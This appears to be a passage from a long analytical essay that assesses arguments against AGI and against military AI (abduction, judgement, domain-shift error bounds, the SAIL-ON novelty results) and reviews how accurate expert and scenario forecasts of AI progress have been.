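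Landgrebe and Smith reply to two theoretical objections. The first is based on the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They answer that the theorem covers fixed functions on a limited range of inputs, and doesn't show that training will ever find the right network. The second is that the brain is a physical system, and a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate any physical system. As materialists, they accept that the mind is physical, but they answer that a simulation would need the equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

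Both replies are sound, but they only defend the thesis against particular objections. The positive argument has a gap, because a method can succeed without a guarantee that it will. People also learn from a limited past, and they often cope with situations unlike any they have met before. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and say that the brain can respond well to such situations without preparation. If a physical organ can do this without a complete mathematical model of the world, it is unclear why a machine would need one. They would answer that the brain isn't running an algorithm, but this assumes the point in dispute.

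The gambling example also shows that mathematics can handle some non-ergodic processes, since a line of arithmetic gives what happens to the typical gambler. Landgrebe and Smith say this simple case doesn't generalise to real complex systems. The obstacle must then lie in those systems' other properties, which they describe here without offering a proof.

Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive when they attack the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. The faulty tests lower scores, while memorisation inflates them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad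 benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible.

But Landgrebe and Smith do predict that machines will fail on fresh tests that developers can't optimise for, because machines "will not be able to cope" with sequences absent from their training data. ARC Prize keeps many of its games out of public view, and Astra coped with them. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem wasn't in the training data either, since no human had found it before. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that games and mathematics are still closed systems, unlike conversation or politics, but that claim is narrower than their prediction.

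### The proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, take a different route. They accept that the mind is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a human exists in principle. What they claim to prove is that nobody can find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

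They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with every advantage. She has perfect data on human behaviour, in the form of pairs of a situation and something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will, free of charge. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that picks suitable behaviours slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

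Here, s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a human might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. She doesn't need to succeed every time, only with a probability that also doesn't shrink too fast as n grows.

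This is a very low bar. If even Dr. Ingenia can't clear it, real engineers with messy data from the internet have no hope. The proof works by showing that a fast method for her task would also solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard:

1. In the hard problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to say which.
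2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. Run it on these strings and labels as if they were situations and behaviours.
3. If a perfect program exists, the method has a fair chance of finding one that beats chance. If none exists, it can't find one. Repeating the process and testing the results on fresh examples shows which case holds.
4. The learning method has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance. That problem is NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems. So Dr. Ingenia can't have one either.

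For a problem like this, the time needed probably grows explosively with n. If the time doubled with each extra bit, a situation described in 100 bits would take about 10^30 steps. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that today's impressive systems are decoys.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the mistake is in what corresponds to step 2. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it also works on any other data that a computer can generate efficiently, including data unlike anything people do. Some of that data is practically impossible to learn from, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody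 can work backwards from the result. Human behaviour has much more structure. For example, a chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and a photograph of a street has patterns that random dots lack.

Guerzhoy shows how badly the proof goes wrong by replacing "human behaviour" in it with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, though neural networks have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

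The objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. They did not prove that human behaviour is one of the things a fast method can't learn. Dr. Ingenia's advantages make her task easier than the real one in some ways, but requiring her method to work on arbitrary data makes it harder, so the proof doesn't show that the real task is at least as hard as hers.

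Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and a demonstration that such behaviour is hard to learn. One possible argument is that people can carry out any algorithm, including those whose results are impossible to learn from examples. But people can't do this for long without pen and paper, and if the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. A repaired proof would also have to allow for methods that suit the data, as convolutional networks suit images. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof leaves open whether AGI is feasible.

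Even a valid version of the argument might not affect the forecasts, because the survey definitions of AGI require a machine to do the work, and none requires it to behave like a person. A chess program can beat every human player with moves no human would choose, and an AI accountant could likewise be excellent without resembling a human one.

### What a working system would refute

Landgrebe and Smith make the strongest claim, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. A single AGI built by any method would prove them wrong.

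The claim about scaling is harder to test. If an AGI had a JEPA-style world model at its core, LeCun and most of AAAI's respondents would be right. If it were simply a larger GPT-6 Astra, LeCun would be wrong, but the respondents could say that they hadn't meant to include reasoning and memory features in "current approaches". The claim is useful only if sceptics name the methods in advance, as LeCun does, because otherwise they can count every successful change as a new method and never be proved wrong.

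No outcome would disprove Chollet's definition, because it specifies what to measure and doesn't predict whether anyone will build AGI. But a working system could still make the definition look inadequate. If an AI did every desk job well but needed a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn each one, it would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI and fail Chollet's.

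Dreyfus's criticism of explicit rules would still hold if an AGI learned from examples, and might even help explain why that approach worked. But if the AGI were a program in a data centre, his doubts about machines without bodies would be wrong.

If a new system could do human work, the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, which is about learning from arbitrary data, would still hold mathematically, but their conclusion about AGI would be harder to defend. They could call the system another decoy that does human work without having anything like a human mind, though employers and generals would have little reason to care about the difference.

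## The view that narrow AI gains will not carry over to war

Many writers on strategy accept that AI is superb at Go and very good at recognising vehicles, but think this success is a poor guide to how it will perform in combat. Some of their objections are about how AI reasons, and others are about war itself. The objections about war hold up better as AI improves.

### Abduction and induction

Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the most sweeping argument in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They say that command, from small engagements up to grand strategy, depends on abduction, while machine learning performs induction. They think that neither can substitute for the other, and that more data and computing power will therefore not make AI much more useful in command.

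Induction generalises from many cases to a rule, while abduction reasons from an effect to the cause that would best explain it. Suppose a unit finds a bridge unguarded. The enemy had retreated in 40 of the last 50 such cases, so induction suggests an 80% chance that it has retreated again. But the commander also sees fresh tyre tracks leading off the road into a wood, and the enemy's radios have been silent since dawn. A retreating column would probably have kept to the road and used its radios. An ambush would explain all of this, so the commander infers an ambush. The Duke of Wellington, quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *The other side of the hill*, called this reasoning "guessing what's on the other side of the hill".

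Computers can do part of this. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, point out that probabilistic software can already find the likeliest explanation for a patient's symptoms. It uses Bayes' theorem, in which h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

At the bridge, the starting probabilities are 80% for a retreat and 20% for an ambush. Suppose the tracks and the silence would occur in 5% of retreats and 60% of ambushes. Multiplying gives 0.04 for a retreat and 0.12 for an ambush, so the chance of an ambush is now 0.12 / 0.16, or 75%.

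The harder part is thinking of an ambush at all. The calculation compares only the explanations on the list, so if the enemy has mined the bridge and wants the unit to cross it, the software will not find that explanation unless someone has listed it. In 2018, Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* reported that the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies were funding research on machine abduction in the hope of working out what adversaries intended.

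Language models can now suggest further explanations. Floridi and colleagues don't think this is real abduction, because the models reproduce patterns from human explanations without checking them against the world. But they also cite near-human scores on a test of choosing the best explanation for a story, and a study in which GPT-based assistants proposed new theories of a crime that investigators considered worth exploring. A commander could use such suggestions whether or not producing them counts as abduction.

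A more practical worry is over-abduction, Floridi and colleagues' term for a model's tendency to offer an explanation when it should report that the answer is unknown. An enemy could exploit this by planting evidence that fits a familiar story. Connecting the model to other sources would help, since it could then request another drone flight over the wood before giving an answer.

Hunter and Bowen consider undecidability the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every case of it. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is undecidable, and war is surely no simpler. But undecidability rules out only a method that always works. People play Magic well without such a method, and generals have always fought wars without one.

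### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters.

Suppose an AI gives a 90% chance that a shape in a photograph is a launcher and a 10% chance that it is a civilian lorry. If V is the value of destroying a launcher and C is the harm of hitting a lorry, a strike is worthwhile when 0.9 × V is greater than 0.1 × C, that is, when V is more than a ninth of C. A better AI might be 99% sure, which would lower the threshold to a ninety-ninth of C, but no photograph can show how large C is.

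Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect better AI to make human judgement more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. They sort military work by how much data it provides and how difficult its judgements are:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines can take over (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (errors in targeting) |
| Difficult judgements | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

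Combat tends towards the bottom right, and an intelligent enemy will try to push it further that way. If an AI gets good at solving one problem, the enemy has a strong incentive to present it with a different one.

This argument is stronger about who should decide than about what AI can do. Part of judgement is authority. A government is entitled to decide how much risk to civilians it will accept, and a more capable AI wouldn't change that. But judgement also includes the skill of working out what the government would want in a case it didn't foresee. Good staff officers regularly do this for their generals, and it is largely a prediction about someone else's preferences. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to blur.

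A Marine planner's experience at US Forces Japan fits this distinction. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) reports that language models there quickly drafted several coherent accounts of the headquarters' mission. Each broke down in a different place, usually because it put one of the command's roles above the others. That helped the planners see where the commander had to make a choice. Denzel argues that better data could never have settled that choice, because somebody with authority has to set priorities.

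### Data, practice and stable institutions

In a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that AI has done so well in business because companies have plenty of data and repeat similar tasks many times a day. Laws, contracts and technical standards also keep the data consistent and make other people's behaviour fairly predictable. Wars, by contrast, are rare and differ from one another, and no authority stands above both sides to enforce rules.

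The enemy also interferes with the data. Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military*, by Tom Stefanick, contrasts this with social media, where users supply labelled pictures for free and hardly anyone tries to corrupt the result. Armed forces have to build special sensors and pay people to label what they collect, while their adversaries hide the most useful signals or send false ones.

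Lindsay also checks war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning:

- The task links well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs.
- Large sets of examples exist, or somebody can create them.
- Goals are clear, and so is the feedback.
- The task needs no long chains of reasoning that draw on broad knowledge or common sense.
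- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
- Some error is acceptable.
- The thing to be learned doesn't change quickly.
- The task needs no special dexterity or mobility.

Lindsay thinks the condition about error is the only one that war satisfies at all easily, and that even this one fails in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. But his list dates from an earlier stage of AI. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the need for long chains of reasoning is no longer a good reason to rule it out. The conditions about examples, feedback and change are less dated, because a more capable model doesn't make wars more frequent or their results clearer.

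Lindsay's historical precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan in the 1980s for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on it because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for it. Military software normally becomes reliable through use and repair, and Parnas described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix it. The shield would have had to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against warheads and decoys the enemy could alter on the day. AI can now write and repair code far faster than Parnas's colleagues could, but it still couldn't test the shield in a real nuclear war beforehand.

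Lindsay argues that a task becomes easier to automate as routines and shared standards make it more predictable, so supply, personnel and medical work are better prospects than combat. Even a battlefield has some stable parts, such as its geography and each army's own procedures. His position is more useful than Hunter and Bowen's because it predicts where AI will succeed as well as where it will fail.

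### The error bound for a new setting

Learning theory offers a more exact way to think about these problems. In 2010, the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a theorem about models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photograph shows a real tank. For any model h, it sets a limit on the error in a new setting:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + d + λ

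The term d measures how far the two settings differ in ways that matter to this type of model. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models of the type, between how often the two models disagree with each other in the old setting and how often they disagree in the new one. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, old plus new, that any single model of the type could achieve. It is large if no one model could do well in both settings.

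The proof is short. Call the model with the smallest total error h*.

1. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two models disagree. The new error of h is therefore at most the new error of h* plus their rate of disagreement.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most d higher than it was in the old setting.
3. In the old setting, the models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their old errors.
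4. Adding these up gives the old error of h, plus d, plus both errors of h*, which together make λ.

More training data from the old setting can reduce the first term, but not the difference between the settings. An enemy can increase both of the other terms. Camouflage mainly increases d, because a tank under netting may not resemble anything in the training photographs.

Decoys can increase λ even if d stays at zero. Suppose that, in the old setting, 98% of the photographs that looked like tanks showed real ones. The enemy then puts out inflatable copies until half of such photographs show fakes. The photographs look the same as before, so d is zero. A model that always answers "tank" is wrong 2% of the time in the old setting and 50% of the time in the new one. No model has a lower combined error, so λ is 52%. The bound is 54%, and the model's error in the new setting is 50%. A bigger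 network trained on the same photographs would do no better, because real tanks and decoys look the same in them.

The theorem compares two fixed settings, but an enemy who has watched the system work can choose the new setting to exploit the system's weaknesses. If developers retrain the model, the enemy can change tactics again. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* describes the fog of war as a mixture of missing information, planted misinformation and delay in learning the truth. The delay favours the enemy, because developers can't correct a model until somebody discovers which tanks were fake. The enemy can also deceive the operators. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* warns that adversaries may exploit automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

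But the bound is only an upper limit, so a model may do well in a setting where the bound is high. The bound can also exceed 100%, in which case it rules nothing out. The value of λ also depends on what information the model receives. If a thermal camera shows that the decoys have no warm engines, a single model may be able to handle both settings. A written warning about decoys would help less, but a language model, unlike a classifier that sees only photographs, could at least use it to become less confident without retraining.

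### What SAIL-ON found

In February 2019, DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme on this problem called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). The agency wanted AI that could cope with fixed rules and also with an enemy's surprise moves, changing weather and unfamiliar ground.

*NovPhy* (2023) explains that the SAIL-ON programme counts a situation as novel if it violates a stated or unstated assumption in an AI agent's model of the world. The programme's working group divided novelty into eight classes: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. A new type of drone would be a novel object. An enemy that stopped trying to capture a town and tried only to tie down its defenders would have a novel goal. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists rules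 instead of environments, and adds that researchers graded each class as easy, medium or hard to adapt to. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) reports that Navy researchers have begun to match these classes to military situations. They want to measure whether an agent can detect a change, describe it and adapt.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives results from one of the programme's tests, which used the board game Monopoly. An independent evaluator ran trials of 100 games, in which the agent played against three simple programs. During one game in each trial, the evaluator changed something about Monopoly and kept the change for the rest of the trial. This early test used only three types of novelty: class (a new kind of thing), attribute (a new property of a familiar thing)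 and representation (a new way of encoding the same information).

The agent won 76% of games without any novelty. After a change, it won the following shares:

| Type of novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 71% | 65% | 29% |
| Attribute | 70% | 94% | 62% |
| Representation | 75% | 78% | 82% |

In a four-player game, an agent no better than its opponents would win 25% of the time. The hard class changes therefore removed almost all of the agent's advantage, and its best competitor did better on them, winning 43% of the time. Most other changes did little harm, and one made winning easier.

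The agent did not cope better with the changes it detected more often. It detected the medium and hard representation changes only 32% of the time but won at least as often as before. It detected the hard class changes 48% of the time but still lost most of those games. A military system would therefore need much more than the ability to detect unfamiliar situations.

The average of these results would be a poor guide to war, because a real enemy would look for the equivalent of the 29% case and use it repeatedly, whereas the evaluator did not choose its changes to beat this particular agent. However, these agents are now old, and GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that current models adapt much better to new rules, although those games had no enemy either.

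### Joining cyber and physical attacks

An operation that combines a cyberattack with an air raid is harder to predict than either alone because their effects interact. Suppose an air raid has a 30% chance of success against working radar and a 90% chance when a cyberattack has switched the radar off. The cyberattack destroys nothing by itself, so the whole gain of 60 percentage points comes from combining the two. An AI could study thousands of separate cyberattacks and air raids without learning of that gain.

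Timing matters too, as in the 2025 strikes on Iran. With 30 possible cyber actions, 30 physical ones and ten delays between them, planners have 9,000 combinations to consider, before they allow for anything the enemy does. Armed forces carry out few such operations, keep the details secret and may be unable to use the same intrusion twice, so no data set could cover more than a tiny fraction of the combinations.

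Both of the added terms in the error bound can grow here. The hacking data and the bombing data might each match the coming war well, but events would occur together in new ways, which increases d. The same evidence can also mean something different, which increases λ. A power cut in peacetime is usually a fault, but an hour before an air raid it is more likely to be an attack. In *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), Kase, Hung and colleagues, who include US Army researchers, expected this mixture of physical and information warfare to require advances in AI reasoning.

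A planner who understands how the parts work, however, does not need to have seen every combination. One who knows that a radar depends on a single power station can predict what will happen to the radar if the station fails. Human planners already have to reason this way, because they lack the data too. Simulations can supply more practice, but only with interactions their builders knew about. The lack of data is therefore a strong objection to an AI that can only match new cases to old ones, but a weaker objection to one that can reason about causes.

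### Replies to the military case

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to others. Decoys are a serious problem for a weapon that picks its own targets from pictures, but they hardly matter for a program that schedules deliveries of spare parts. Hunter and Bowen treat machine learning as another name for narrow AI, as does Lindsay's article. Language models don't fit the description of narrow AI, so objections based on narrowness are now much weaker, but objections based on the enemy or on the rarity of war still apply to them.

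The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* notes that people can, at least in principle, check whether a classifier has identified a vehicle correctly and retrain the classifier if it hasn't. A model that helps plan a campaign is harder to validate, so a high score at identifying vehicles is little reason to trust its plans.

Another reply is that people also do badly in war. By Lindsay's own account, when a war breaks out, at least one side has probably misjudged the balance of power or the other side's interests, since both would otherwise have preferred a deal. To be useful, an AI only has to help its side make better decisions than the enemy's staff. But identical copies of a model are likely to share the same weaknesses, while human commanders are less likely to all make the same mistake. An enemy who learns to fool one copy may therefore be able to fool them all.

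Some military writers think this debate underestimates what is coming. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, expects AGI within a decade and thinks it will immediately upend strategy. Zweibelson imagines American and Chinese AGIs taking control of national defences in 2030 and destroying each other's systems within hours, leaving people alive but without modern technology. The scenario is based on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a thousand copies of an AI could write a thousand doctoral dissertations and use the results to improve themselves.

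Writing a thousand dissertations would not give an AI experience of war, so this doesn't answer the objections about data and feedback. But those objections may not need an answer, because an AI that was very good at research could design better missiles, sensors and cyber weapons for human officers to use. Its owner could gain a huge advantage even if the AI commanded badly. Lindsay expects a weaker enemy to respond by avoiding battles it would lose. It might drag the war out, spread it to places where the new weapons are absent, or attack civilians.

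## How accurate expert forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI by 2050, but the same forecasters have also predicted many smaller events that can now be checked. Since 2021 most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, most of all in mathematics, while some company leaders and *AI 2027* predicted certain developments too early. This record is of limited help in choosing between AGI dates, because forecasters whose dates are far apart often make similar predictions for the next year.

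The founders of AI were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of amateurs and to earlier predictions that had already failed.

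Two current medians fall inside that window. In 2023, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 24 years away. In 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a median of 2050 for AGI, also 24 years away. This may be a coincidence, since researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave a date 45 years away. Forecasts with numbers and short deadlines are a better test of accuracy.

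### Mathematics

In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to get 12.7% right by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model got about 50%. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell at the 66th. Both were near the middle of his range, which is a good sign, but two results are very little evidence.

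People again underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd joined the LEAP panel and forecast that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a more optimistic forecast than most. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Part of the panel's mistake was about how benchmark scores grow. Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. The odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, come closer to growing at a steady rate. On FrontierMath the odds rose from 0.02 in November 2024 (a score of 2%) to 0.67 at the end of 2025 (40%), a 33-fold increase in 13 months. Nine more months at that rate would have given odds of about 7.5, or a score of 88%. That is a little below the real score but far closer than the panel's forecast, though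 it is easier to pick the right curve afterwards.

Forecasts were furthest off on famous open problems. In the late-2024 AI Impacts survey, the median date for AI to solve one was about 2054. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came out 28 years earlier, in September 2026. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

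A median of 2054 is compatible with some chance of an early solution, so the size of the miss depends on how much chance. LEAP's experts, who answered in 2025, looked more optimistic. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, their median was a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues add that a quarter of the experts gave about 81% and another quarter only about 30%. If each forecaster thought the problem equally likely to fall in any year, the answers convert as follows:

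| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI Impacts respondent | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
| Cautious LEAP expert | 30% by 2040 | 2% |
| Median LEAP expert | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
| Optimistic LEAP expert | 81% by 2040 | 10% |

Even the optimistic experts therefore gave only about a 10% chance to something that happened roughly a year later. Most forecasters probably expected the yearly chance to rise over time, which would make their estimate for the first year even lower. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, partly because he saw a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

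### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

The best comparison of different kinds of forecaster comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what AI went on to do:

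| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters were too cautious about AI, the superforecasters more so. But both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured. Correcting for the errors about AI by assuming that technology always beats expectations would therefore produce bad forecasts about other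 technologies.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no better than extending the trend. The Institute notes that the rules were fairly hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

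When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its eighth LEAP survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon of any AI model was 1.5 hours, meaning that the model could complete tasks that take people 1.5 hours about 80% of the time. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This gives some support to people who forecast AI by extending trends, but they still have to choose which trend.

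Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means one doubling every seven months, the long-run rate METR originally reported. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already concluded at the start of April that the horizon was doubling about every four months. At the four-month rate, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of six. One model's score can be off by a factor of two, so the May figure alone is weak evidence. But in October Todd still thought six hours was on track.

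### The forecasts for 2025

Forecasters have also had some successes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and X. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

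| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The almost perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it, and the two errors happened to cancel.

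The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high more because of flaws in the test than because of slow AI progress. Epoch AI's reviewer doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, based on an estimate that 5–10% of the problems were faulty. But the audit that led OpenAI to drop the benchmark found serious flaws in about 82 of its 500 problems. If every one of those flaws made a correct solution fail, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 88%.

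Forecasts about the world outside benchmarks were worse. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

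Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, so forecasters judged their uncertainty reasonably well there, but only 58% did on revenue. Revenue forecasts were still too low a year later. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

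### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The *AI 2027* scenario is unusually easy to check because it contains so many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had changed with how fast it changed in the scenario. A score of 1 means that it changed as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. They estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario’s pace.

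The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at $20 billion rather than $18 billion. On time horizons, the grade was 1.04 or 0.66, depending on whether progress was compared with the trajectory from the authors' model or the one they mistakenly drew on their graph.

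The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions and then averaged the groups. A plain average over the individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. To their credit, they preferred the lowest figure even though they were grading their own predictions. Later data raised the estimated pace to about 75% in a July update, and in August Lifland and colleagues estimated it at 70–90%.

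Slower progress of this kind delays the scenario but doesn't refute it. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become 32, so this transition would begin around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. At 90%, it would run from about spring 2027 to spring 2028. Some shortfall was to be expected, since the authors' median forecasts were somewhat later than the scenario.

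The scenario depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research, and its forecast of that speed-up now looks too low rather than too high. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the speed-up was smaller than the scenario had said. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that it was five months ahead of the scenario and far ahead of their own model. The speed-up may really have changed that fast in nine months, or it may be that nobody can measure it well enough to grade a forecast of it.

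Company leaders have missed some dates more clearly. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned tracker from AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of those four had 2025 deadlines: Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. The only forecast marked correct was of the Olympiad gold medal, on which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet against Paul Christiano.

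The site picks "the loudest public predictions", so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often such people are right. Some of its verdicts also depend on how it interprets the predictions. The fourth miss is Geoffrey Hinton's statement in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training as radiologists. The site grades it by employment, and the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows the career advice was wrong, but a hospital can employ more radiologists while software reads some scans better than they do. Similarly, the site counts Altman's forecast about agents as a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo call their own passage about AIs working more like employees in 2025 "fairly accurate".

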